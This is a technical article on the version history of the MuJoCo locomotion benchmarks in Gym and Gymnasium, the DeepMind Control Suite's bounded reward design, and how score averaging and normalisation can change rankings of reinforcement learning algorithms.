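Besides the contact forces, other parts of these tasks also changed between 2016 and 2024. The table below combines the summary of earlier releases in the Farama Foundation's v5 announcement with the version history at the end of each task's documentation page. A dash means that neither source records a change.

| Version | First release | Link to the engine | Bodies and physics | Observation | Reward and episode |
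|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | Gym 0.0.1, 2016 | older interface | original | original | original |
| v1 | Gym 0.1.0, 2016 | – | fixes for configuration errors | – | 1,000-step limit for most robot tasks; score thresholds |
| v2 | Gym 0.9.5, 2018 | mujoco-py 1.50 or later | Humanoid's body changes in Gym 0.21.0 | Ant and Humanoid forces read zero on MuJoCo 2.0 | contact cost also zero there |
| v3 | Gym 0.12.0, 2018 | same as v2 | users can alter the robot; Humanoid as in v2 | same as v2 | users can change the weights |
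| v4 | Gym 0.24.0, 2022 | DeepMind's `mujoco` package, 2.1.3 or later | users can no longer load an altered robot | Ant has 27 numbers by default | no contact cost in Ant by default; always zero in Humanoid |
| v5 | Gymnasium 1.0.0, 2024 | `mujoco` 2.3.3 or later | equal grip for Walker2d's feet; heavier object in Pusher; users can load any robot | no constant zeros; 105 numbers in Ant, 348 in Humanoid | contact cost back; no survival bonus for the step of a fall; Pusher scored after each movement |

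### Versions 0 to 3

OpenAI soon replaced v0 with v1 to correct several configuration errors. Version 1 also raised the step limit to 1,000 for most of the robot tasks, which by itself makes v0 and v1 scores incomparable. With the same gait, a hopper that earns 2.5 points a step scores 250 points more for every 100 steps added to the limit.

Version 2 moved the tasks to mujoco-py 1.50 or later, which uses a newer engine. Henderson and colleagues ran their 2017 comparisons on v1, so their scores come from an older engine than the 2020 TQC scores, which come from v3 on MuJoCo 1.5.

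Version 3 let users change the reward weights, the random variation in the starting position and some details of the robot, so the name no longer specified a single task. For example, someone who lowers Ant's control weight from 0.5 to 0.001 is still running "Ant-v3". Pusher never had a v3, so a paper that reports "the v3 tasks" and includes Pusher must have used another version for it.

The developers also broke the versioning rule in Gym 0.21.0, when they slightly changed the Humanoid's body but kept the names v2 and v3. According to Gymnasium's documentation, training results from before and after that release are not comparable. The contact forces also worked on MuJoCo 1.5 but read zero on 2.0, so "Humanoid-v3" can refer to four different tasks, depending on the Gym release and MuJoCo version.

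### Version 4 and the end of mujoco-py

Version 4 replaced mujoco-py, which was no longer maintained, with DeepMind's package. The Farama Foundation's documentation gives 2.1.3 as the oldest engine version that v4 accepts, but its v5 announcement gives 2.2.0.

The older versions stayed in the library so that researchers could reproduce earlier work, but keeping them there became harder each year. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*, mujoco-py was delaying support for Python 3.13, so in June 2025 Gymnasium 1.2.0 moved v2 and v3 to a separate package, Gymnasium-Robotics. Gymnasium no longer includes v0 or v1.

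### What version 5 repaired

Version 5 first appeared in a test release in February 2024 and then in the full release of Gymnasium 1.0.0 on 8 October 2024. Most of its changes add options or fix errors in the information that the environment returns with the reward, but a few change the task itself.

According to Gymnasium's Walker2d page, the left foot had a friction coefficient of 1.9 in v2, v3 and v4, and the right foot had 0.9. The coefficient is roughly the largest sideways force a foot can resist before it slips, divided by the force pressing it down, so under the same load the left foot could resist about twice as much sideways force as the right. A policy could therefore learn a lopsided gait that pushed off with the left foot and let the right one slide.

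In Walker2d v5, both feet have a friction coefficient of 1.9. It is hard to predict whether this raises or lowers scores, because the right foot can now push harder without slipping but, according to the documentation, also takes more force to move. The penalty for effort in Walker2d is very small, so any effect on the score has to come through speed or falls.

Before v5, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid gave the survival bonus on every step, including the one on which the body fell. In the default settings a fall ends the episode, so the error added one bonus per fall, which is 5 points in Humanoid and 1 in the others. A Humanoid that falls on its 20th step gets 100 points in bonuses under v4 and 95 under v5, while one that stays up for all 1,000 steps gets 5,000 under both.

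The Farama Foundation reports that this repair makes learning faster, but its announcement gives no figure. In effect, v5 adds a penalty of one step's bonus for falling, which is small for a good policy. At a discount factor of 0.99, staying up indefinitely in Humanoid is worth 500 points in bonuses alone, so losing 5 more points makes a fall 1 percent worse. The penalty matters more early in training, when the body falls within a few dozen steps whatever the policy does and has far fewer future bonuses to lose. Any gain in learning speed probably comes from this stage.

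Version 5 removed values that were always zero from the observations. These included the ground's contact forces and, in Humanoid, the motor forces for the joint that connects the torso to the world, which has no motor. This cut 28 of Humanoid's 376 values (7.4 percent) and 6 of the 111 in the full version of Ant's observation (5.4 percent). The 5 to 7 percent gain in PPO's training speed, mentioned earlier, is in the same range.

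Removing inputs that are always zero saves time. A network with 64 units in its first layer has 64 weights for each input, so 28 such inputs in Humanoid mean 1,792 weights multiplied by zero at every step. Shorter observations are also faster to store and copy. In Ant, the saving applies only in comparison with a version that included the contact forces, because the default observation grows from 27 inputs in v4 to 105 in v5.

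The environment reports the body's position separately from the reward. In v4, this position was one simulator step out of date. For an Ant running at 5 metres per second, the error is about 5 centimetres, which would matter only to someone using the position to measure distances precisely.

### Pusher and an object lighter than air

In the Pusher task, a robot arm has to push a cylinder to a target. In 2024 the GitHub user HernandezEduin reported in the discussion *Problems with Collisions in Pusher-v4* that the arm behaved differently when a policy trained with TD3 on MuJoCo 2.3.7 was run on later releases. Collisions between the arm and the cylinder stopped working with MuJoCo 3.0.0, released in October 2023.

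According to one of Gymnasium's maintainers, MuJoCo's developers did not consider this a bug in the engine. The fault was in Gym's model file, which gave the cylinder a density of 0.00001 kilograms per cubic metre, about a hundred thousandth that of air. The cylinder is 10 centimetres wide and 10 centimetres high, so it weighed about a hundredth of a milligram. Bug fixes in the new engine exposed the mistake, and the Farama Foundation now warns on its *Pusher* page that v4 is not compatible with MuJoCo 3.0.0 or later.

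A user could not have identified the problem from the score. Every part of Pusher's reward is negative. At each step the environment deducts the distance in metres from the object to the target, half the distance from the fingertip to the object, and a control cost. An episode has 100 steps, and the object always starts more than 0.17 metres from the target. If the arm can't move the object, the first deduction alone totals at least 17 points under any policy. A researcher who saw every algorithm stuck below −17 might have concluded that the task was hard.

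Repairing the model took several attempts. Andreas Kallinteris, who did much of the work on v5, sent HernandezEduin a version with a density of 0.01, but the arm still occasionally went through the object. With 0.001, the arm pushed the object very slowly. Kallinteris suggested moving on to validation only after HernandezEduin raised the density to 0.5. According to the *Pusher* page, the object in v5 is denser than air, which would put its density above about 1.2.

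By then the test release contained Pusher-v5 with the faulty object, and Kallinteris first argued that the repair should wait for a possible v6, since researchers might have started using v5. Another maintainer replied that users had to install a test release deliberately. Kallinteris agreed to an exception to the versioning rule because the bug was so serious, so "Pusher-v5" in the first test release is a different task from "Pusher-v5" in Gymnasium 1.0.0. The maintainers blocked Pusher-v4 on MuJoCo 3.0.0 and later. But the normal installation remained at Gymnasium 0.29.1 until October 2024, so for almost a year ordinary users could run the broken combination without any warning.

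Version 5 also changed Pusher's reward. Earlier versions calculated the two distances before the engine carried out the action, and v5 calculates them afterwards. An episode's total therefore includes the final distances instead of the initial ones. If the object begins 0.3 metres from the target and ends on it, the return is higher than in earlier versions by 0.3 points plus half the decrease in the distance between the fingertip and the object. The score changes little, but the reward for an action now reflects what that action did.

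### Engine changes that leave the name alone

Pusher's failure was unusually easy to notice, because an arm that passes through an object looks wrong on video. Most changes in the engine are much smaller. The slight shifts between releases described in the documentation arise because computers round the result of every operation, so the order of the arithmetic matters. In standard double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

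Even a rounding difference that small can grow. If a hopper's foot touches the ground slightly earlier, the contact force changes, and so does the next hop. After a few hundred steps the two simulations may have little in common, so the same policy with the same seed can get different scores on two releases. The average over many episodes should hardly change, because the rounding difference favours no particular behaviour. Rounding therefore prevents exact reproduction of a training run, but it is unlikely to explain a large gap between two averages.

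Some releases change the method of calculation itself. MuJoCo's *Changelog* lists two such changes in 2025 that could affect the Gym tasks.

- Version 3.3.0, from February, made a new method of detecting collisions between convex shapes the default. This probably matters most for Pusher, where capsule-shaped fingers push a cylinder. The bodies in the running tasks are mostly spheres and capsules on a flat floor, which are simpler cases. Users can switch back to the old method.
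- Version 3.3.6, from September, changed the results of the RK4 integrator, which computes the forces at four points within each simulator step and combines them. The solver finds contact forces by improving on an initial guess. Previously each of the four calculations started from the answer to the one before. Now the saved guess changes only at the end of the full step, so the solver converges more slowly. The developers regard this as a bug fix and offer no way to restore the old behaviour.

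The second change does not affect Pusher, whose model file selects a simpler integrator, but it does affect the standard Hopper and Ant models, which use RK4. Hopper-v5 results from MuJoCo 3.3.5 and 3.3.6 therefore come from slightly different simulations. The *Changelog* does not estimate how much this changes the motion of a legged body, and the effect on scores may well be too small to measure with five or ten seeds.

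An old version name can also refer to newer software. EnvPool, the faster reimplementation mentioned earlier, runs on MuJoCo 3.6.0 and follows Gymnasium's v4 and v5 tasks. It still accepts many v2 and v3 names as aliases so that old programs keep working. Someone who requests "Hopper-v3" from EnvPool therefore gets a task that runs on a version of MuJoCo released after OpenAI's v3.

### Which versions researchers use

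The documentation recommends v5 because it has the most features and the fewest bugs, and keeps v4 for reproducing earlier work. Both are in current use. SLM Lab's *Continuous Benchmark* reports v5 results for PPO, SAC and CrossQ, a newer relative of SAC, from runs between January and March 2026 with four seeds per result. Among the papers discussed earlier, the one on calibration-risk routing also uses v5, Tanaka and Mahmood used v4, and *Agent2World* describes the v4 version of Ant.

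Researchers have reasonable grounds for staying on v4. Moving to v5 means rerunning the older algorithms to compare them with a new method, which can take more computing time than testing the new method itself. As a result, two papers from the same year may both report a score on "Ant" when the policy's input was 27 numbers in one and 105 in the other.

Some papers don't state the version, so readers have to infer it from other details. For Ant and Humanoid, the observation size identifies the version or at least narrows it down, as the earlier table of contact forces shows. Observation size doesn't help for Hopper and Walker2d, because it is the same in every version.

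### The maintainers' view of the robots

Every version uses robot models from about 2012, which the foundation considers unrealistic. Each release since v1 has added fixes and options but kept the same models.

According to the Farama Foundation's page, the Ant is 75 centimetres tall but weighs less than a kilogram, with 327 grams in the torso and 146 in each leg. A real robot of that height needs motors, a battery and a frame that can carry them, so skills learned on the Ant's light body may not transfer to it. The Ant can still be used to test whether an algorithm can learn at all.

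The foundation's other claim, that TD3 and SAC can solve even the most complex tasks, is better supported for some tasks than for others. Published scores support it for Ant, where SAC averaged 6,160 in the TQC paper's tests, just above the documentation's threshold of 6,000. For Humanoid, it depends on what counts as solved. SAC's score of 7,760 in the same tests corresponds to roughly 2.2 metres per second, a jogging pace, ignoring the reward's penalty terms and assuming the humanoid stayed upright throughout. The claim looks too strong for Humanoid Standup, because the torso stayed low in the published results described earlier.

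Version 5 lets users load their own robot models in place of the outdated bodies. The foundation suggests the Ant task for four-legged robots, Humanoid for two-legged ones, and Swimmer for robots that swim or crawl. Its example for the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, uses a control cost weight of 0.05 and a permitted torso height of 0.195 to 0.75 metres. Its example for the OP3, a small humanoid, sets both cost weights to zero and removes four groups of observations designed for the original figure. The foundation also recommends a control step between 0.01 and 0.1 seconds. The default Hopper and Walker2d use 0.008 seconds, so they act slightly more often than recommended.

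Following this advice makes the task more realistic but its name less informative. A Go1 running in "Ant-v5" has a different body, control weight and rules for falling from the standard ant, so its score can't be compared with the Ant-v5 scores in other papers.

### Comparing scores across versions

Whether a v4 score can stand next to a v5 score depends on the task. Assuming default settings and similar engine releases, the same behaviour compares as follows:

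- Half-Cheetah and Swimmer scores are directly comparable, since these tasks have no survival bonus and no contact forces, and none of the v5 repairs applies to them.
- Hopper scores differ by at most 1 point an episode, and only if the hopper falls.
- Walker2d scores are not comparable because the right foot grips differently.
- Ant scores differ by at most 40 points for the same movements, but the learning problem is different because the policy receives 78 more inputs. Switching off the contact inputs and setting the contact weight to 0 in v5 gives almost exactly the default v4 task.
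- Humanoid scores differ by the contact cost, which can reach hundreds of points. With the contact weight set to 0 in v5, the remaining difference is 5 points for a fall.
- Pusher scores are not comparable because the object has a different weight.

Scores from v3 and v4 should be comparable on the running tasks other than Ant and Humanoid, since the developers of v4 aimed to reproduce the v3 training curves. The version histories list no change to the default tasks between v2 and v3, so comparing those scores depends on whether both experiments used the same engine and, for Humanoid, whether both used Gym versions from before the 0.21.0 release or both from after it. Scores from v0 or v1 were produced with an older engine and are best left out of a table with later ones.

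Rankings of algorithms can also change between versions, as they might have done when the contact forces disappeared. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) tested how far rankings carry over by running algorithms on several variants of Hopper. The choice of benchmark suite could drastically change how well the algorithms seemed to perform, and the variants did not appear to be representative of one another. Variants from different suites differ more than v4 and v5 of the same task do, so the result shows how large the effect can get. A difference of one point per fall is unlikely to change a ranking. Reversals are more likely in Walker2d and Ant, where the fixes change how the body moves or what the policy observes.

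The most reliable comparison is to run both algorithms on the same version and engine. If the baseline was published on v3, researchers can either retrain it on v5 or run the new method on v3, which requires Gymnasium-Robotics and the unmaintained mujoco-py. Running the new method on v1 requires an old copy of Gym.

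## The DeepMind Control Suite: rewards held between 0 and 1

Rerunning algorithms on the same version makes their scores comparable on one task but not across tasks, because a good score is 4,000 on Hopper and 18,000 on Half-Cheetah. In January 2018 DeepMind released the Control Suite, a set of MuJoCo tasks that share one scoring scale. *DeepMind Control Suite*, the paper that introduced it, lists this common reward structure among the main differences from Gym. The designers wanted learning curves that people could read without knowing each task, and a single measure of performance for the whole suite.

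The benchmark set has 28 tasks. According to the paper, the suite has an equivalent of every body in Gym's tasks except the ant, though the table shows that the equivalents are loose.

| Body | In Gym | In the Control Suite |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 6 motors; run as fast as possible | 6 motors; run at 10 m/s or more |
| Hopper | 3 motors; hop forward fast | 4 motors; stand up, or hop forward |
| Swimmer | 3 links; swim forward fast | 6 or 15 links; bring the nose to a target |
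| Humanoid | 17 motors; walk forward fast | 21 motors; stand, walk at 1 m/s, or run at 10 m/s |

### One scale for every task

In every benchmark task, the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 when the body is at or near its goal. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, whatever the body does, so every return lies between 0 and 1,000 and all learning curves can be plotted on the same axis. The designers left one family of tasks, a chain of sliding masses called LQR, out of the benchmark set because its rewards are unbounded.

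These rules remove the need for a survival bonus, because a policy can't end an episode by falling. A fallen body stays in the simulation and earns little or no reward until it gets up.

The suite also handled time limits more carefully than Gym did in 2018. Its environments return a discount factor with each reward, and this factor stays at 1 even on the last step. That marks the end of the episode as a truncation, which Gym had no separate way to signal at the time.

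Because the reward is at most 1 per step, no state can be worth more than 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 with a discount factor of 0.99. One of the algorithms the designers tested was D4PG, a version of DDPG whose critic predicts probabilities over a fixed range of returns. They could use a range of −150 to 150 for every task, and they kept every other setting the same across tasks too. That range would be too narrow for a good policy on Gym's Hopper, which has a value of 250, and far too narrow for Humanoid Standup.

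Later evidence suggests that the bounded rewards make learning easier to set up. The reward scaling in Lee and colleagues' SimbaV2 made much less difference on the Control Suite than on the Gym tasks.

### The tolerance function

The designers built these rewards with a function called tolerance. It takes a measured quantity, such as the height of the torso, and returns 1 if the quantity lies within chosen bounds. By default, it returns 0 everywhere else. If the designer also sets a margin, the output instead falls smoothly outside the bounds and reaches a chosen value at a distance equal to the margin.

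Suppose a task requires the head to be at least 1.6 metres above the ground, and the reward falls linearly from 1 to 0 over a margin of 0.4 metres below that height. The reward is then 1 at a head height of 1.7 metres, 0.5 at 1.4 metres, and 0 at 1.2 metres or lower.

Other shapes never quite reach 0. The swimmer's reward falls with the distance from its nose to the target along a Lorentzian, a curve with a long tail. A Lorentzian with the value 0.1 at the margin has the formula 1 / (1 + 9x²), where x is the distance divided by the margin. Its value is 0.31 at half the margin and 0.03 at twice the margin. A swimmer far from the target still earns slightly more by getting closer, which the learning algorithm could not learn from a flat zero.

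Most tasks with legged bodies have more than one requirement, such as staying upright and moving forward, so the designer has to combine several reward terms. The product of two terms between 0 and 1 is no larger than the smaller one, so it stays in that range. Their average does too, but their sum could reach 2.

Averaging the terms of a reward encourages different behaviour from multiplying them. If a body is perfectly upright (1) but isn't moving (0), the average is 0.5, so it would collect 500 points out of 1,000 for standing still, whereas the product would give it 0. Gym's Humanoid adds its terms, which is why a motionless figure can score so well there. When terms are multiplied, though, small shortfalls compound. A body that reaches 0.8 on each of five terms scores only 0.33, and a reader who sees 330 out of 1,000 may think it is failing at one of them.

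### The cheetah with and without a cap

The cheetah has the simplest reward of the running tasks:

reward = max(0, min(v / 10, 1))

Here v is the forward speed in metres per second. The formula is the tolerance function with bounds from 10 to infinity, a margin of 10 and a linear fall to 0. Gym's Half-Cheetah rewards speed without limit and deducts a control cost, while the Control Suite's cheetah reward has no such deduction. The table compares full episodes at a steady speed.

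| Speed | Control Suite return | Gym return before control cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s backwards | 0 | −1,000 |
| 2 m/s | 200 | 2,000 |
| 5 m/s | 500 | 5,000 |
| 10 m/s | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 18 m/s | 1,000 | 18,000 |

Speeds like the one in the last row occur in Gym. *WarpSAC* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses 18,165 points as its reference for a strong Half-Cheetah. TD7, a successor to TD3, reached that score after 5 million steps, which corresponds to an average speed of 18.2 to 18.8 metres per second. The Control Suite's cheetah may be built differently, so it may not be able to reach that speed. But if an algorithm did reach it there, it would score no higher than one that stopped improving at 10 metres per second.

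The cap also means that a higher Control Suite score near 1,000 reflects a steadier run or a quicker start, and is little evidence of a higher top speed. A cheetah that alternates between 8 and 12 metres per second averages 10, but it scores 900, because it earns 0.8 on the slow steps and only 1 on the fast ones. In Gym it would earn as much as a cheetah running at a constant 10.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the benchmark is for. Researchers can move on to a harder task once algorithms reach the maximum score on a capped one. An uncapped task keeps separating algorithms for years, though eventually by speeds that a real machine of that shape would be unlikely to reach.

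### Learning agents as testers

A task can easily turn out much harder or easier than intended, or a policy may solve it by an unintended trick. Testers spent more than ten person-years checking the Atari games used as a benchmark. People cannot control a humanoid with 21 separate motors by hand, so the Control Suite's designers needed another way to check their tasks.

The suite's developers ran several learning algorithms on every task and looked for two kinds of problem. The first was unstable physics. A simulator moves forward in small time steps, and if these are too long, errors can build up until the simulation breaks down. Shorter steps are safer but take more computing time. Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures in simulation, observed in 1994 that such creatures will find any bug that gives them free energy, even a rounding error. Learning algorithms are good at finding these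 bugs too. The second problem was tasks that nobody could solve, or that the algorithms solved in the wrong way.

The designers revised each task until the physics was stable and at least one algorithm solved the task as they intended. Tasks that met this standard went into the benchmark set. The others went into an extra set, which includes balancing two or three poles on one cart and fitting a peg into a slot. A task could qualify for the benchmark set even if other algorithms failed at it. On a task in which an arm brings a ball to a target, D4PG averaged 896 points after 100 million steps, while DDPG and A3C, which learns from fresh experience gathered by many parallel workers, both scored below 1.

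This check would probably have caught a problem like Gym's curled-up Swimmer, because the designers looked at how the algorithms solved the task as well as at their scores. But it could expose only the tricks that the algorithms of 2017 could find, and a stronger algorithm may find others. A later change to the engine can also break a task that once passed, as happened to Gym's Pusher.

### The same score on different tasks

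A common axis makes it easy to see how far a score is from the maximum, but the same distance can mean different things on different tasks. After 100 million steps of learning from camera images, D4PG scored 524 on the cheetah and 482 on a version of cart-pole in which the cart has to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. The two learning curves would suggest about the same level of success.

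On the cheetah, 524 points means the policy averaged at least 5.2 metres per second, roughly half the target speed, provided it never ran backwards. The cart-pole task gives a reward of 1 when the pole is up and 0 otherwise. A score of 482 could come from a pole that stays up for 482 steps in every episode, or from a policy that succeeds in 60 percent of episodes, at about 800 points each, and never raises the pole in the rest. Something like the second is more likely, because the standard error is 57 points for the cart-pole score and only 7 for the cheetah score.

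How close an agent can get to the maximum score of 1,000 also depends on the task. On the acrobot, a two-part pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint, D4PG did not get above 600. The designers thought this was probably close to the best possible, because the acrobot earns little while it is still swinging up. To score 1,000 on the humanoid's running task, the figure would have to run at 10 metres per second, about the pace of an elite 100-metre sprinter, from the first step. D4PG's humanoid scored 931 for walking and only 464 for running, although it almost certainly moved faster in the running task.

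*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* avoids comparing scores for this reason. Its author, Florian Dorner, considers it unclear whether twice the score means twice the performance in any meaningful sense, so he picked a fixed score for each task and looked up how many training steps published algorithms had needed to reach it. For 2,000 points on Gym's Half-Cheetah, the best algorithms' efficiency doubled about every 9 months. For 400 points on the Control Suite's walking task, learned from images, it doubled about every 5 months, though over a much shorter period. Twice as many steps is easier to interpret than twice as many points, but someone still has to choose the score, and 2,000 points on Half-Cheetah is an average of only 2.0 to 2.6 metres per second.

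### Whether rankings carry over from Gym

The Control Suite also starts and ends its episodes differently. Gym's hopper begins upright and its episode ends if it falls, so its policy never has to learn to recover. The Control Suite's hopper begins in a random configuration, and its episode always runs for 1,000 steps. It may have to get up before it can hop, and an untrained hopper can spend whole episodes on the ground, learning very little.

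The differences between the two suites seem to affect some algorithms more than others. In Henderson and colleagues' tests on Gym's Hopper, TRPO, which learns from fresh experience, far outscored DDPG. On the Control Suite's hopping task, DDPG averaged 501, while A3C scored 0.5 after 100 million steps, with 15 seeds. On the cheetah tasks, DDPG was ahead in both suites. However, A3C and TRPO are different algorithms, and the two studies used different code and training times, so this is only weak evidence that a learning method that suits one hopper may fail on the other.

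Wu and colleagues tested WarpSAC, a version of FlashSAC that learns more often from recent experience, on both the Control Suite and Gym. They trained it with and without FlashSAC's rescaling of the network weights, using five seeds and a million steps on each task. The version with rescaling finished highest on the Control Suite's humanoid running task, but the version without it finished slightly higher on Gym's Humanoid-v4. Both versions beat FlashSAC on both tasks, by more than they differed from each other. With five seeds, the small reversal between the two versions could be chance.

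Both results fit the earlier finding in *Can we hop in general?* that the choice of suite can change how good an algorithm looks. Algorithm rankings can also change between newer benchmarks. Thilges, Celik and colleagues (2026) compared their algorithm, AMDP, with several others in *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching*, using ten seeds per task. One of their benchmarks was MuJoCo Playground, a 2025 collection of tasks that run on graphics processors, which includes its own versions of Control Suite tasks.

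On those versions, a competing method called DIME did as well as AMDP. On Playground's humanoid robots, DIME did poorly, and another method, REPPO, scored slightly higher than the standard form of AMDP. On HumanoidBench, a set of harder humanoid tasks, AMDP beat all the other methods by a large margin. These differences probably come from the more complicated bodies and the settings, some of which differed between benchmarks, rather than from the reward scale. Tests on the Control Suite tasks alone would have suggested that AMDP and DIME were equally good.

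### HumanoidBench and MuJoCo Playground

Later benchmarks on MuJoCo borrowed the Control Suite's tools without always keeping its scale. Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *HumanoidBench*, created 27 tasks for a simulated Unitree H1, a real humanoid robot, with two dexterous hands and 61 numbers in each action. They reused the tolerance function. The walking reward multiplies terms for head height, an upright torso, low effort and a speed of at least 1 metre per second, so the maximum is again 1,000. But the episode ends if the pelvis drops below 0.2 metres, and other tasks leave the range entirely:

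- In the reaching task, the robot earns up to 5 points a step for staying upright, 5 for having its left hand within a metre of the target and 10 more for having it within 5 centimetres. A perfect episode is worth nearly 20,000 points.
- In the pushing task, moving a box to its target earns 1,000 points once and ends the episode. Every other step costs a little, depending on the distances.
- In the basketball task, scoring a basket earns 1,000 points and ends the episode.
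- In the kitchen task, the maximum is 4.

The bonuses are large because success ends the episode. Until it makes a basket, the basketball robot can earn up to 1 point a step for as many as 500 steps. Without the bonus, a robot that scored early would miss out on the remaining points, and the best policy might be to hold on to the ball. The bonus makes it worthwhile to end the episode early, whereas Gym's survival bonus rewards the robot for keeping it going.

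Even when rewards stay between 0 and 1, a random policy can score very differently from task to task. Wu and colleagues list its scores on 14 HumanoidBench tasks, including 2 points on the hurdles and 273 on crawling through a tunnel, although the published rules for both allow 1,000 steps and at most 1 point a step. The hurdles reward multiplies its terms, whereas the crawling reward is mostly a weighted sum, with 60 percent for posture and low effort and 40 percent for speed, so a robot can collect points without crawling. A score of 300 therefore shows much more progress on the hurdles than in the tunnel.

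Wu and colleagues rescale the results from several benchmarks so that they can combine them. The table shows the score they treat as 1 on each benchmark that runs on MuJoCo or a version of it for graphics processors.

| Benchmark | Score that counts as 1 | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Control Suite, humanoid and dog tasks | 1,000 | the highest possible return |
| HumanoidBench | 700 to 12,000 | the benchmark's thresholds for success |
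| MyoSuite, hand tasks | 100 | success in every attempt |
| MuJoCo Playground, humanoid robots | 40 | what agents reach after long training |
| MJLab, walking robots | 100 | a fixed figure for all four tasks |
| MJLab, robot arms | 20 | a fixed figure for all four tasks |
| Gym running tasks, v4 | 4,075 (Hopper) to 18,165 (Half-Cheetah) | TD7 after 5 million steps |

A rescaled score of 0.8 on the Control Suite is 80 percent of a limit set by the reward formula, so no algorithm can score above 1. On Playground's humanoids, 0.8 is 80 percent of what earlier agents achieved, so a better algorithm could score 1.2. The Control Suite's 2018 scale avoided this dependence on earlier results only because every reward in the suite had the same limit.

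The learning programs also need adjusting. The Control Suite's designers gave D4PG one range of returns for all 28 tasks. Thilges and colleagues, whose critic also predicts probabilities over a fixed range, had to change their critic's range to suit each benchmark's returns, because it would have given the same value to all returns beyond the edge of the range.

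## Averaging over tasks: raw means and normalised scores

A paper that tests an algorithm on several tasks usually also gives one overall number, and the simplest is the average score. A plain average is reasonable on the Control Suite, because every return lies between 0 and 1,000. On the Gym tasks, the average depends mainly on the tasks that give the most points.

Humanoid Standup is the extreme case. A 5 percent gain on a score of 152,000 adds 7,600 points, which a policy can earn by keeping its torso 2.3 centimetres higher on average. Doubling a Hopper score of 3,800, the threshold in Gymnasium's documentation, would add 3,800 points. The average raw score over the two tasks would therefore rise twice as much from the 5 percent gain on Humanoid Standup as from doubling the Hopper score.

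### One table, two rankings

The same thing happens with ordinary running tasks. The table gives the average returns that Henderson and colleagues measured for four algorithms, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. The last two rows, calculated from their figures, give the plain average and the average after dividing each score by the best score on that task.

| Task | DDPG | ACKTR | TRPO | PPO |
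|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 5,037 (3,664 to 6,574) | 3,888 (2,288 to 5,131) | 1,255 (999 to 1,464) | 3,043 (1,920 to 4,165) |
| Hopper | 1,632 (607 to 2,370) | 2,546 (1,875 to 3,217) | 2,965 (2,854 to 3,076) | 2,715 (2,589 to 2,847) |
| Walker2d | 1,582 (901 to 2,174) | 2,285 (1,246 to 3,235) | 3,072 (2,957 to 3,183) | 2,926 (2,514 to 3,361) |
| Swimmer | 31 (21 to 46) | 50 (42 to 55) | 214 (141 to 287) | 107 (101 to 118) |
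| Raw mean | 2,071 | 2,192 | 1,876 | 2,198 |
| Mean of score / best score | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

TRPO ranks last by the raw mean and first by the normalised mean, while the other three algorithms keep their order. It scored highest on three of the four tasks but trailed DDPG by 3,782 points on Half-Cheetah, which lowers its four-task average by 946 points relative to DDPG's. On Swimmer it scored seven times as much as DDPG, which raises its average by only 46 points relative to DDPG's.

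TRPO's first place in the normalised ranking also depends on Swimmer. Without that task, the normalised means are 0.82 for PPO, 0.79 for ACKTR, 0.75 for TRPO and 0.69 for DDPG, which puts TRPO third. TRPO has the best Swimmer score, 214, so it gets a normalised score of 1 on that task, even though 214 is well short of good swimming.

### What the confidence intervals allow

Henderson and colleagues calculated the intervals with the bootstrap. A program draws five runs at random from an algorithm's five, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this 10,000 times, and the spread of the averages shows how much the result depends on which seeds were used.

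The intervals for TRPO and DDPG don't overlap on any of the four tasks, so TRPO's three wins and one loss are all fairly reliable. PPO and ACKTR are much harder to separate, since their intervals overlap on every task except Swimmer.

If the errors on different tasks are independent, the intervals also give a rough margin of error for the averages. For the raw means, it is about 300 points for PPO, 460 for ACKTR, 450 for DDPG and 70 for TRPO. PPO leads ACKTR by 5.5 points, too little to rank one above the other. DDPG leads TRPO by 194 points, less than half of DDPG's margin. The normalised means have margins of 0.07 to 0.12, which are small enough to put TRPO ahead of DDPG but too large to separate TRPO from PPO.

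These margins treat the best score on each task as exact, but it is uncertain, and dividing by it makes every other algorithm's normalised score uncertain too. If TRPO's true Swimmer average were 141, the bottom of its interval, TRPO would still have the best score and get a 1 on Swimmer. PPO's normalised score there would rise from 0.50 to 0.76, and the two algorithms would tie at 0.81 overall.

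Single-task comparisons can be just as weak. ACKTR's average on Walker2d was 44 percent higher than DDPG's, but a t-test gave p = 0.33, and the bootstrap interval for the difference ran from −81 to +112 percent. Henderson and colleagues also checked whether five runs were enough to detect a real improvement, by multiplying an algorithm's results by 1.25 and counting how often the bootstrap found the change significant. Five runs were enough for TRPO on Hopper, but the test tended to miss the 25 percent gain for less stable combinations of algorithm and task.

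### Random play as 0 and TD3 as 1

Dividing by the best score in a table has another drawback, which is that the numbers change whenever somebody adds a better algorithm. Recent papers use fixed reference scores instead:

normalised score = (score − random score) / (reference score − random score)

Score normalisation comes from Atari research, where 0 is the average score of random play and 1 is the average score of professional game testers after about two hours of practice. People can't control a simulated humanoid by hand, so on the MuJoCo tasks the reference is another algorithm's score.

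Lee and colleagues used TD3's scores on five v4 tasks as the reference, taken from the paper that introduced TD7. Kim and colleagues used the same random scores but took TD7's result after 5 million steps as the reference. The table shows SimbaV2's scores after 1 million steps, normalised both ways.

| Task | Random | TD3 | TD7, 5 million steps | SimbaV2 | Normalised by TD3 | Normalised by TD7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
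| Ant | −70 | 3,942 | 10,133 | 7,429 | 1.87 | 0.73 |
| Half-Cheetah | −289 | 10,574 | 18,165 | 12,022 | 1.13 | 0.67 |
| Hopper | 19 | 3,226 | 4,075 | 4,053 | 1.26 | 0.99 |
| Humanoid | 120 | 5,165 | 10,281 | 10,545 | 2.07 | 1.03 |
| Walker2d | 3 | 3,946 | 7,397 | 6,938 | 1.76 | 0.94 |
| Mean | | | | | 1.62 | 0.87 |

The same five scores average 1.62 or 0.87 depending on the reference scores used to normalise them, so a reader comparing normalised means from two papers has to check the references first. The choice of reference also changes which tasks look strong. Ant is SimbaV2's second-best task when normalised by TD3 and its second-worst when normalised by TD7.

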